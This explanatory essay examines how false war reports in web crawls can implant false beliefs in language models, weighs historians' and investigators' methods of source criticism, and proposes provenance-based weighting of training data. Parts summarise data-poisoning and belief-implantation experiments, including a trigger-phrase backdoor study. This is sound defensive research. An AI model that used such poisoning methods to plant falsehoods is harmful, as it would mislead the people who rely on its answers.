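Fabricated war footage usually shows a dramatic event that did not happen, but dramatic events are plausible during a war. Iran did strike Tel Aviv, so a false claim that missiles destroyed another street there contradicts very little that a model has learned. A far less plausible claim, such as that Iran had sunk Tel Aviv into the sea, would probably be as easy to dislodge as the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

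Some researchers doubt that these models believe anything in the ordinary sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model trained in this way may be playing a role, or may hold to a claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues checked for role-play by asking questions where a false answer could cause real harm. On the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff, a trained model gave the false answer much more often than one told to pretend. This is evidence against simple role-play, though the gravity example shows that context still matters. The distinction matters little to someone who asks a chatbot what happened in a war and gets a false answer either way.

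### Fewer refusals after training

The original Llama declined to answer about 50 percent of the time when asked about events after its cutoff, saying the events were too recent. After training on the false documents, it declined about 20 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, and their belief scores exclude refusals. The scores therefore understate the practical change, because a user who would have received no answer now often receives a false one.

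Training on true reports would presumably also reduce refusals, which would be an improvement, but false reports can make a model just as ready to answer. A developer who saw fewer refusals after an update might reasonably conclude that the model had learned about recent events, even if the reports it learned from were false.

A model may also stop revealing where a claim came from. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to treat any claim in a marked part of its instructions as something it already knew. This worked less well for events after its training cutoff, because the model kept attributing the claim to its instructions. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim were more likely to state it as their own knowledge and to stand by it when challenged.

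Sutradhar and Roger also found that training models on documents about a single false claim weakened their ability to tell real names from fictional ones, even when the names were unrelated to the claim. They tested this by asking whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional names was real or fictional, then having the models complete the sentence "It is". If false news reports had the same effect, a model might become more likely to accept an invented person such as Jepp Hansen, the Danish pilot, whether or not it had read about him.

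### What made the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. False claims usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well when the total amount of training was the same.

DFRLab found roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl. The researchers used as many for a single claim, but the Pravda articles cover a great many stories, few of which are likely to have reached even 2,000 articles in the crawl. A mistaken report about a major attack could reach that number in a day, because newspapers all over the world would repeat it.

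With the total held at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of one text gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on many kinds of document, but they used the claim much less in related reasoning. Near-copies of one agency report might therefore be enough to teach a model that a strike took place, while a mix of news, commentary and forum posts would also teach it to draw conclusions from the strike.

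The apparent reliability of the documents made hardly any difference. The researchers rewrote them to refer to well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the claims took hold equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief a little on some tests. Documents were more effective when they stated the claim directly and were consistent with the rest of the story, which mattered much more than whether they looked realistic. Krestnikov's experiments with false mathematics also found that consistent errors did more damage than inconsistent ones.

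Warnings that a document was false reduced learning mainly for egregious claims, even when the warnings listed the exact parts that were false or called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The model correctly identified such documents as untrustworthy when the researchers asked it directly, but it still learned the claims in training. The researchers fully prevented this only by training the model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend.

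Fact-checks may still be useful as training text, because they differ from the documents in the experiment. After the notice, each of those documents argued for the false claim throughout, much like a false post with a warning label above it. A fact-check spends most of its length arguing against the claim.

### First reports and later corrections

The explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023 shows how quickly the account of an event can change. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas controls, blamed an Israeli air strike and said about 500 people had died. Within hours, news organisations around the world put this in their headlines. Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket, and American intelligence agencies agreed, estimating 100 to 300 deaths. The ministry later put the death toll at 471.

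On 23 October, the New York Times acknowledged in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims. In late November, Human Rights Watch reported that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket but called for a full investigation. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, has disputed Israel's account. The cause is still contested. People who read only the first day's headlines would not have known how little evidence supported them.

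A crawl can copy the web at any point while corrections to a false account are accumulating. Suppose news sites publish 1,000 articles with a false account on the first day, then 200 accurate articles each day after that. The false articles make up 83 percent of the total after one more day, and 14 percent after another thirty, even if none are deleted. A model whose training data ends just after the event therefore learns about it mostly from false articles.

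Early reports also tend to depend on the same few sources. If no reporter has reached the site of an explosion, fifty articles about it may agree because they all repeat one ministry's statement. Satellite images, witness accounts and analyses of the crater come later. In the first days, an honest mistake can therefore be repeated as consistently as organised propaganda, without anyone coordinating it.

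A false claim about an older subject appears alongside years of accurate text. A new event has no such text, and the accounts that contradict a false report may not exist yet. This also makes corrections easier, because a later true account does not have to displace years of false ones. If a developer trains the next model on a crawl from a month later, false accounts of the event may no longer be the majority.

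Developers usually combine many crawls and release a model months after its cutoff, so the lag between reports and corrections mostly affects events from the last few weeks of the data. For example, the correction of the fake Ben Gurion Airport video appeared four days after the August 2026 crawl ended. Every cutoff falls before some false reports have been corrected, and in a long war there will be several such reports.

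Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model trained on false documents would change its answers after finding a correction through a search tool. A detailed true account in the search results greatly reduced belief in the false claim, and worked far better than arguing with the model or pointing out contradictions. But a detailed false account was about as effective at changing the answers of a model that had never learned the false claim. Live search can therefore correct a falsehood learned in training, but on a question with few reliable pages it can also lead a model to abandon a true answer. Slocum and colleagues did not report training a model on true documents after it had learned the false ones, so their experiment does not show how easily a later update would correct it.

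### How far the results apply to ordinary training

Churina and colleagues found that answers about specialised facts or facts involving dates were harder to change than answers about familiar ones. This seems to count against the idea that recent events are especially exposed, but it is only weak evidence about last month's news because the questions covered settled knowledge, such as the year the First World War ended. A model has read that date many times, and no false report about it can arrive before the truth. The result is still a good reason not to assume that every claim with a date in it is easy to change.

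The training conditions are a bigger problem for *Believe It or Not*. Half of the documents were about a single claim, none disputed it, and they came after all the model's other training. Without the added web pages and a further adjustment to the training, the models' answers to distantly related questions sometimes included the false claim. Even with both, the subject came up somewhat more often than in the original model's answers. A real update would be far less concentrated than the training in either this experiment or the one by Churina and colleagues, and would include reports that contradict one another.

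The amount of false text is more realistic than its concentration. Zhang and colleagues mixed roughly one million tokens per false comparison into ordinary text, which is at the lower end of the range in which claims took hold for Slocum and colleagues. But neither experiment used real news.

Larger models are unlikely to solve the problem. Slocum and colleagues trained models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters to accept six false claims, and the larger models held the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, was among the easiest to train to accept them, although the researchers had to train it on conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents. None of the six claims concerned an event after the models' training cutoff.

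## How historians, archivists and investigators test a source

The models in *Believe It or Not* learned false claims about equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Historians, by contrast, try to find out who made a document, when, and how that person could have known, before they believe its claims. They call this source criticism. Archivists have a related method for official records, and investigators of war crimes have one for footage they find online.

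### Who made it, where and when

Historians test a document through external criticism, which establishes what it is and where it came from, and internal criticism, which establishes how far to believe it. The German historian Ernst Bernheim set out this method in an influential 1889 textbook, and the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos followed in 1898 with *Introduction to the Study of History*.

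Langlois and Seignobos considered a document useless if nothing could be known about its author, place or date. A signature creates only a presumption about who wrote a document. In the 1860s, the forger Vrain-Lucas sold the mathematician Michel Chasles letters signed as Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were authentic.

A historian tests a signature by comparing the document with others of known origin. A poem in eleventh-century handwriting cannot be by Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221. Forgers often get the set formulas of official documents wrong, and they also let modern words slip in. The historian then looks for traces of the document elsewhere. If nobody quoted an early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who saw it then was a known fraud, it is probably modern.

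The historian Marc Bloch used the Vrain-Lucas case to show that one lie often leads to another. Vrain-Lucas also sold Chasles letters in which Pascal discovered gravity before Newton. A critic objected that they contained astronomical measurements made after Pascal's death, so Vrain-Lucas forged letters in which Galileo supplied the measurements. The critic then pointed out that Galileo was already blind on the date of one of these letters, and Chasles soon produced another that dated his blindness later. The letters supported one another, but this was not evidence that any of them was genuine, because one man had written them all.

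Langlois and Seignobos think too much distrust does almost as much harm as too little. They cite Father Hardouin, a Jesuit who decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. They also warn that external criticism only gets rid of bad documents, so a historian who has shown that a letter is by Caesar still has to decide whether Caesar was lying.

### What the author could know and wanted believed

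In internal criticism, historians assess each statement in a document separately, because an author may be right about one thing and wrong about the next. They consider whether the author had a reason to lie. Langlois and Seignobos advise looking for the advantage the author expected, which may differ from what a modern reader would want. They also advise remembering that people lie for their party or country. They are especially suspicious of vivid writing, because names, numbers and picturesque details make a story feel true but are as easy to invent as the rest.

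An honest author may still have been in a poor position to know what happened. A soldier in the middle of a battle sees little of it, and he mixes up what he saw when he writes a memoir years later. Even a general who describes his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him, and figures for the dead are usually estimates. Historians therefore try to trace a statement to the first person who made it and judge how reliable that person was. Often they can't identify that person, which leaves them little basis for judging the statement.

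False stories can also arise without anyone lying. Bloch served in the French army in the First World War and published an essay on the war's rumours in 1921. APHG's *Marc Bloch dans la Grande Guerre* (2026), a worksheet from the French association of history and geography teachers, covers one of his examples. French soldiers, who expected to find spies, confused Bremen (Brême in French), a German prisoner's home town, with the French town of Braisne and concluded that he had been a spy there. Bloch vouches for another case in which people mistook the shadows of two owls in a belfry for secret signals.

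Bloch himself sometimes accepted false claims. On 13 July 1914 he gave a speech on how to criticise testimony, *Critique historique et critique du témoignage*, at a school prize-giving in Amiens. Later that summer, near the end of the French army's retreat, a superior told him that the Russians were bombarding Berlin. He dimly sensed that this was absurd but was too exhausted to give up such a pleasant idea, as he admits in a passage reprinted in APHG's *Son travail sur les fausses nouvelles* (2026). A footnote to London Review of Books' *The Force of the Anomaly* adds that his book on the fall of France in 1940 cites Hermann Rauschning's fake conversations with Hitler three times without question.

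### Ten copies, one witness

If three medieval chroniclers describe an event in the same way, but two of them copied the third, there is only one witness. Langlois and Seignobos compare this to marking exams, where shared mistakes reveal copying between two candidates who sat next to each other. People who saw an event separately never report the same details in the same order. Accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are therefore better evidence than accounts that match perfectly. Langlois and Seignobos would not rely on agreement between two accounts unless it was clear that the accounts were independent.

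A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a report of an airstrike is four times as likely to appear if the strike happened as if it did not. With k independent reports,

odds after = odds before × 4ᵏ.

If one report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, three independent reports multiply them by 64, but three hundred copies of the same report still multiply them by only 4. In pretraining, however, each rewritten copy that survives deduplication gives the model more text from which to learn the claim.

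When only one person reports a fact, Langlois and Seignobos advise historians to write "Thucydides states" and claim nothing more. They complain that historians rarely do this, which absurdly makes ancient history look more certain than modern history. Few people argue about wars that only Herodotus described, because no other account contradicts his, whereas the French Revolution has hundreds of witnesses who contradict one another. Chatbots treated the story of the invented pilot Jepp Hansen as settled because no other source contradicted it.

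If two accounts conflict, it is better to examine how each side arrived at its figure, and to leave the question open if neither had a sound basis, than to split the difference. Averaging the Gaza health ministry's and American intelligence's death tolls for Al-Ahli Arab Hospital, for example, would produce a number that neither had reported.

### Authentic and false

Archivists take many of their ideas from diplomatics, the study of how official documents are created, what form they take and how they reach us. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, traces the field back to a weakness in ancient law. A document counted as authentic because it was kept in a temple, an archive or a public office, so people began to deposit forgeries there. A false story that gets into Wikipedia or a large newspaper gains credibility in much the same way.

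The discipline began with a mistaken accusation in 1675, when the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I to be a forgery. This cast doubt on all the charters of that dynasty, many of which belonged to the Benedictine abbey of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with a treatise based on about 200 documents, which he compared by their material, ink, handwriting, language, standard phrases and seals. A forger might get any one of these right, but it is hard to get them all right.

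Duranti distinguishes three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority vouches for it, diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its time and place and the right person signed it, and historically authentic if its contents are true. A document can have any one of these without the others. For example, medieval landowners who lost a charter in a fire sometimes had a replacement forged, with a counterfeit seal but the same true contents.

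Archivists today more often use three other terms: authenticity, reliability and accuracy. Online Journalism Blog's *3 concepts from archive studies that every data journalist should know* (2018) recommends them to reporters. Suppose a registrar follows every rule but writes the wrong date of birth on a certificate. The certificate is authentic because the registrar issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is reliable in the archivists' sense because a person with the authority and means to record the fact did so by a proper procedure. But it is inaccurate, and anyone who checks only the stamp and signature will get the date wrong.

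A record's reliability depends on how people make it, and its authenticity depends on how they keep it. *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) describes a case in which nobody controlled either process. In 1996, a Canadian commission investigating the army's deployment to Somalia asked for the message logs of the national defence headquarters. Some entries were empty, and some serial numbers were missing or duplicated. Investigators found no proof of tampering, but they could not rule it out because there was no standard procedure and no working security. The commission concluded that the logs were unreliable.

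Duranti considers an unbroken line of custody the safest basis for proving that a record is authentic. Once the people who made a record no longer need it, someone with no stake in its contents should look after it. Almost no viral war footage has such a history, since strangers pass most of it along within hours.

### Investigating footage

The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (OHCHR, 2022) gives investigators a procedure for handling online material that may be used in court. They search for material, quickly assess what is relevant and seems reliable, and then save it, because platforms delete violent footage and people edit their posts. They should record at least the page's address, its source code and a dated image of the whole page. Ideally, they also save the video file, the surrounding comments and any metadata, such as the time of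 upload.

They should also compute a hash, a number that a program derives from every bit of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the number is 256 bits long, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. If

H(file now) = H(file at collection),

then nobody has altered the file in between. This shows nothing about what happened before collection, and a fabricated video has just as good a hash as a real one. Investigators keep the original untouched, work on copies and log everyone who handles the file, which is the chain of custody in digital form.

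Investigators verify footage by examining its source, file and content, and checking whether the results fit together. An account's older posts may show whether its owner was ever in the country where the footage was supposedly filmed. The oldest copy investigators can find may not be the first, because people often share footage privately before anyone posts it publicly. The file's metadata is often missing, since platforms tend to remove or replace it when someone uploads a video.

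The content itself is often the best evidence. Geolocation means finding where somebody filmed a scene, for instance by matching a skyline or a road junction to a map. This is how an investigator could show that footage of the Hong Kong fire was not from Tel Aviv. Chronolocation means working out when it was filmed. On flat ground, the height of a post and the length of its shadow give the sun's height above the horizon:

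angle of the sun = arctan(height / shadow length).

If a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The sun is usually at that height twice on a known date in a known place, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. These methods work well on miscaptioned media but less well on fabricated media, because a generator that starts from a real photograph can reproduce the right buildings and shadows.

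OHCHR does not disqualify a source just because its author is unknown. This is consistent with Langlois and Seignobos, who were writing about documents whose author, place and date are all unknown. The content of a video from an anonymous account can still establish where and when it was filmed. OHCHR also warns of circular reporting, in which several outlets seem to confirm a claim but all took it from the same post.

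### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services often give a report two grades, a letter for the source and a number for the information. NATO countries use a version known as the Admiralty code:

| | Source | | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
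| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the information separately lets an analyst record that a good source has passed on something unlikely (B5), or that a known liar has reported something others confirm (E1). F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgment. An account nobody has seen before gets an F rather than an E, because calling it unreliable would be as unjustified as trusting it.

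A single score for each website would hide these differences, because a newspaper's report on the fake Tel Aviv clip would get the same score as its best work. Langlois and Seignobos wanted historians to label each statement as worthless, suspect, probably true or of unknown value, and they thought criticism alone could never establish more than a probability. Labeling every statement in a web crawl this way would be a large job, but developers could use parts of the method when they select training data.

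### Signed file histories

Content Credentials try to attach a history to a file from the start. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that supports the standard adds a record of what it did, such as taking a photograph, cropping it or generating it with AI. The record includes a hash of the picture. The software then signs the record with a secret key:

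signature = Sign(secret key, record).

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and use a certificate to see who holds the secret key. If somebody changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and if they change the record, the signature check fails. An editor who crops the picture in a compatible program adds a second signed record that refers to the first, so a reader can trace the file's history back to the camera.

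Many platforms drop the attached record when they make a new copy of an uploaded picture, and a screenshot never had one. The standard allows for an invisible watermark or digital fingerprint that helps software find a lost record in a database, but this works only if somebody stored the record there. Most genuine pictures have no credential, so a missing one is not a sign that a picture is fake.

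Duranti described a digital signature in 2001 as a seal, and the comparison still fits. A seal on a charter shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it, but the charter may still contain a lie. A photographer could point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated explosion and get a valid signature. More often, the caption is false. If a signed picture of the Hong Kong fire appeared under the words "Tel Aviv tonight", the signature would still be valid because it covers only the file. A reader who opened the record might find the real date and place, if the camera had saved them. A news agency can sign its captions too, but this proves only that the agency wrote them.

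### The flag at Dobropillya

In mid-October 2026, Russian commanders told President Putin that their troops had taken Dobropillya, a town in eastern Ukraine, and Putin announced its capture. The Russian Defence Ministry circulated drone footage of a soldier waving a Russian flag from the window of a badly damaged building. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) relays a Financial Times investigation, published on 9 November, into this and similar clips.

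The ministry published the video, but *Російські військові використовували дипфейки для тверджень про захоплення Добропілля та Білого Колодязя* (2026), from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua, reports that its origin remains unknown. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that investigates wars from public sources, examined the footage and found that the flag suddenly changes position and appears attached to the pole by its opposite edge. He ruled out video compression and camera errors and concluded that this part of the video is fabricated.

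The Russian defence ministry made the same kind of argument in July, when it dismissed a video of soldiers raising a Ukrainian flag in Kostiantynivka as AI-generated. *Минобороны раскрыло фейк о поднятии флага Украины в Константиновке* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, lists the ministry's reasons: a figure in a window moves unnaturally, the flag behaves oddly, the soldiers stand still with closed mouths during an address, their uniforms are too clean, and the picture quality has been deliberately lowered. The ministry had a strong interest in this conclusion, because Russia had announced the capture of the whole city on 3 July.

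A critic with a stake in the matter can still be right, so each reason should be weighed separately. Clean uniforms and poor image quality are common in genuine videos. A real flag cannot switch which edge is attached to its pole, and anyone with the footage can check for this without trusting Leviev. On this evidence, the case against the Dobropillya video is much stronger, but the odd movements in the Ukrainian one deserve the same frame-by-frame check.

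Critics with no stake in a dispute also make mistakes. *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, correctly identifies a video of American soldiers raising the flag on Iwo Jima in 1945 as AI-generated, but wrongly states that no authentic footage of the moment exists. Bill Genaust, a Marine cameraman who stood near the photographer Joe Rosenthal, filmed it in colour.

Even though the Dobropillya video was exposed as fake, the Russian army could have held the town. Like the landowner with the burnt charter, it could have faked evidence for something true. The commanders' incentives make this less likely. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for advances encourages commanders to invent them. One described how an officer boasts of a captured village to a colonel, who tells a general, and so on up to Putin, by which time the troops may already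 be retreating. Everyone in that chain gives the same account, but at most one of them saw the village. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia fakes Kostiantynivka capture as reality* (2026) reports a similar accusation from a Ukrainian general, who said in June that Russian commanders had first reported the city's capture and then looked for evidence.

The direct evidence about Dobropillya also points to Ukrainian control. On 20 October Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, said that Ukraine held the town, and the National Guard reported control of the settlements around it. Both belong to the same government and have reason to agree, so they are not independent sources. Stronger evidence comes from the Financial Times, which reported that Ukrainian troops were still holding their lines inside the town nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement. The articles in The New Voice of Ukraine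 and h.ua are not additional evidence, because both repeat the Financial Times investigation.

Even a genuine video would not have proved that Russia controlled the town. Ukrainian officers said that Russian soldiers slipped into nearby villages in pairs to film themselves with a flag, and that Ukrainian troops then killed them. Such footage would pass every test of authenticity, including geolocation and signature checks, but would show only that two men had stood there briefly. An analyst using the Admiralty code might rate the ministry's video D or E for the source and 5 for the claim that Russia controlled the town.

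The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, has identified 35 videos from Russian units and pro-war bloggers that were probably generated or altered with AI. In some, soldiers have impossible proportions, or people and flags vanish into the bushes. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) had already reported in September that Russian sources increasingly used such videos to claim places they had not taken. In July, for example, a blogger posted a clip of an oversized soldier outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz. A week later the Russian defence ministry announced the village's capture, while the Ukrainian general staff said Russian troops were 10 kilometres away.

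The count of fakes makes any new flag video from these sources more suspect, but it cannot prove that a particular one is fake. It is also probably too low, because analysts find the clips with visible faults and may miss the convincing ones. Several pro-war bloggers on Russia's side have mocked army units for their crude fakes. This is some of the best support for the count, because the bloggers would presumably prefer the victories to be real.

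Daniel Mealie, who leads the think tank's work on satellite and map evidence, believes that individual units make the videos on their own initiative, without central direction. If so, the 35 clips have many makers with the same motive, and their agreement that Russia is advancing is weak evidence. More videos have appeared since the investigation. On 15 November a Russian blogger posted one of an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, crediting the 3rd Army Corps. Katola (2026) reports in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that ISW described the video as AI-doctored and had already linked the same corps to suspected fakes.

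## Choosing and weighting training data by where it came from

Developers could apply some of these tests before training, by leaving out web pages of doubtful origin or giving them less weight. DFRLab argues for filtering at this stage because blocking a site in live search is far easier than retraining a model that has already learned its stories. It recommends searching Common Crawl for known propaganda and removing it before the next models are trained. It expects small companies and makers of open models to need this most, because they rely more on public crawls and tend to filter them less rigorously.

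The 250-document experiment that DFRLab cites tested trigger phrases, not false beliefs. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues better support removing documents before training, because neither warnings in the training documents nor later arguments did much to stop models from believing plausible false claims. Removal avoids this problem if the developer can tell which documents to remove.

### What current pipelines do about origin

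Most open pipelines make little use of information about who published a page. *Olmo 3* starts with a blocklist of web addresses, but it covers spam and adult sites. TildeOpen is an exception, because its developers excluded Russian state propaganda. A blocklist takes little compute and removes everything on a listed site, however well written, but somebody has to identify the site first.

After deduplication, the Olmo developers sort pages into 24 topics and divide each topic into 20 levels of quality, which gives 480 groups. They then decide how often to repeat each group. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and use the top 5 percent seven times. A developer could repeat trusted sources in the same way, but Olmo's score reflects how a page is written, not who published it. Olmo's method could therefore use a polished false report seven times and discard an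 honest but clumsily written witness statement.

Deduplication limits repetition, but it can also destroy evidence of where a text came from. The Olmo developers mention that pages with many copies tend to be of higher quality, and that their method loses this signal. For news, the number of copies is an ambiguous signal, since a good agency report and a propaganda story can both have hundreds. A list of the copies with their web addresses and dates would be more useful, because it could show which site published the text first and which sites republished it.

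Filters that score whole pages can also miss text that outsiders add to those pages. Graf and colleagues found that planted reader comments did not significantly affect whether a page passed the quality filters.

*JT-Safe* (2025) describes a pipeline meant to make training data safer and more reliable. Its tools include knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the connections between them) that cover academic and industrial fields. Such a database could expose a false statement about chemistry, but it would contain nothing about last week's airstrike until somebody had established what happened.

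Other researchers rate whole websites. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) scored 2,672 sites from 0 to 1 by combining two public lists of dubious sites with four other signals, such as the age of a site's address and how often fact-checkers had dealt with it. They designed the scores for browser extensions that warn readers, but a developer could use them to select training data. However, a monthly crawl covers tens of millions of sites, so nearly all of them would have no score.

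Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, tried to fill this gap by predicting a site's credibility from its text, its links and how both change over time. Their best model separated credible sites from the rest with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for the best earlier method. But most of that accuracy probably has little to do with news. Of about 660,000 labelled sites, fewer than 5,000 came from lists of misinformation, while the great majority came from collections for detecting phishing, in which a fake site steals passwords. A model trained only on the misinformation labels classified 47 percent of all the test sites correctly, no better than guessing.

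Their test on news sites is more relevant. Experts had rated 11,520 of them on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model had a mean error of 0.107, compared with 0.167 from giving every site the average rating. Its largest error was more than half the scale. This accuracy is enough to rank unknown sites roughly, but not to decide whether to believe a particular report.

A blocklist or a site rating could filter out a well-written false report only if the report appeared on a site with a bad record. Neither would have filtered out the AI-generated video of Tel Aviv that the Times of India ran as real, unless the developer excluded the whole newspaper.

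### Counting origins instead of pages

Historians count independent witnesses, and developers could do the same by grouping pages that depend on one origin. Deduplication tools already do part of this. They break each page into short sequences of words and calculate

similarity = sequences on both pages / sequences on either page.

Near-copies score close to 1. But if a journalist rewrites a ministry's press release, the score is low even though the ministry is still the only source. To catch this, a developer would need other clues, such as a video or an unusual mistake that appears on both pages, a link, or the words "the ministry said". Checking billions of pages for such clues would be very expensive, but it may be practical for pages about a limited number of disputed events.

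Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages about whether a town has fallen. Of these, 960 repeat a defence ministry's claim that it has, all copied from one video. The other 40 derive from five observers who say it hasn't. A count of pages would favour the ministry's claim by 96% to 4%.

The simplest correction is to give each page a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of pages with the same origin. The ministry's 960 pages then have a total weight of 1, and the observers' 40 pages a total weight of 5. The claim's share of the weighted text falls from 96 percent to 17 percent. The developer can then multiply all the weights by the same number, so that the model still gets enough text to learn about the town. A milder correction, such as a weight of 1/√n, might not be enough. If each observer accounted for eight pages, the claim would still make up 69 percent.

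This correction treats all origins as equally reliable, but the developer may have reason to trust some more than others. Suppose the ministry is right about such things 60 percent of the time and each observer 80 percent of the time, and that the town was as likely to have fallen as not before anyone reported on it. A report from a source with reliability r multiplies the odds of what it claims by r / (1 − r). The ministry's video therefore multiplies the odds that the town fell by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Each denial divides them by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. With five independent denials,

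odds that the town fell = 1 × 1.5 / 4⁵ ≈ 0.0015,

which is a probability of about 0.15 percent. If all five observers are repeating one person, only one denial counts. The odds are then 1.5 / 4, or 0.375, and the probability is about 27 percent. If a program treated all 1,000 pages as independent, it would put the odds that the town fell at about 10¹⁴⁵ to 1.

Checking whether denials of a claim are independent of one another is as important as checking whether the reports supporting it are. Real sources are often only partly independent. On Dobropillya, for example, Budanov and the Ukrainian National Guard should count as more than one source but less than two, because they answer to the same government.

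A low probability doesn't justify deleting all of the ministry's pages, because the ministry did publish the video and a model should be able to say so. The developer could keep a few pages that attribute the claim to the ministry and drop most of those that state it as fact.

Models don't seem to make this kind of correction by themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from different sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. The models read this information while answering questions, but repetition could have at least as much influence in pretraining.

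Dates could help too. A developer who keeps only the latest of several near-copies, as the Olmo team does, could also record the date of the earliest one. That copy may not be the original, because crawlers miss most social media, but its date shows that the story existed by then.

The developer could also hold back all reports of a new event for a few weeks. Annie Lab's correction of the false claim about Ben Gurion Airport appeared 15 days after the claim, and a crawler would have needed more time to collect it. Waiting would leave the model with less information about recent events, though live search can partly make up for this. Permanently giving early reports less weight would be worse, because eyewitnesses are often among the first to describe an event. After a delay, the developer can compare their accounts with later evidence.

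Corrections also need some protection, because a short correction can score badly in a quality filter, and a popular false article may have hundreds of rewritten versions while its correction has none. A developer could link each correction to the article it corrects, keep the two together, and give the correction at least as much total weight as all versions of the article combined.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

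The reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 in the example are assumptions. Truth-discovery algorithms try to estimate such numbers from the sources themselves. The difficulty is circular, because we trust a source that states true facts, but we often judge whether a fact is true by which sources state it. The algorithms start with a guess and improve it in rounds:

1. Assume that every source is right, say, 80 percent of the time.
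2. Use the sources' reliabilities to calculate how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) shows why copying matters, using an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth sources copied from the third, so a majority vote gets three scientists wrong. Without the two copiers, a vote gets four right and ends in a three-way tie on the fifth. The paper's algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the first source, which has the best record on the other four, and gives its answer a probability of about 90 percent.

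In their method, a source with accuracy A multiplies the support for its answer by

nA / (1 − A),

where n is the number of possible false answers. With one possible false answer, this is the same factor as in the example of the town. With ten, a source that is right 80 percent of the time counts for 40 instead of 4, because independent sources that are wrong will seldom be wrong in the same way. Agreement on an exact death toll is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on whether a town fell, provided that the sources are independent.

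The algorithm looks for shared errors, much as Langlois and Seignobos did when they compared detecting copying to marking exams. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, and each question has ten possible false answers. If the sources are independent, they will give the same false answer to 0.4 percent of questions. If one copies 80 percent of its answers from the other, the figure is about 16 percent. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) applies the same reasoning to ten sources that list US state capitals, and puts the probability that one pair is independent at 0.004 percent.

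*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that shared mistakes are less useful for detecting copying when sites copy a good source, because they then share few mistakes. In the example of the town, the algorithm might catch the sites that habitually copy the ministry's errors but miss five observers who all repeat one honest person. It also needs a record of many claims from each site, because a single shared claim that the town fell would be weak evidence of copying.

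Google made the best-known attempt to apply truth discovery to the whole web. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, in a form such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs made far more mistakes than the websites did. If a page correctly called Obama American but a program extracted "Kenya", a simple algorithm would count the error against the page. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs and the websites separately, and could rate 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites.

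The ratings had almost no correlation with PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. The researchers manually checked 100 sites with high trust ratings and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Common Crawl also prioritizes well-linked pages, so it probably collects many popular but unreliable sites and misses some obscure reliable ones.

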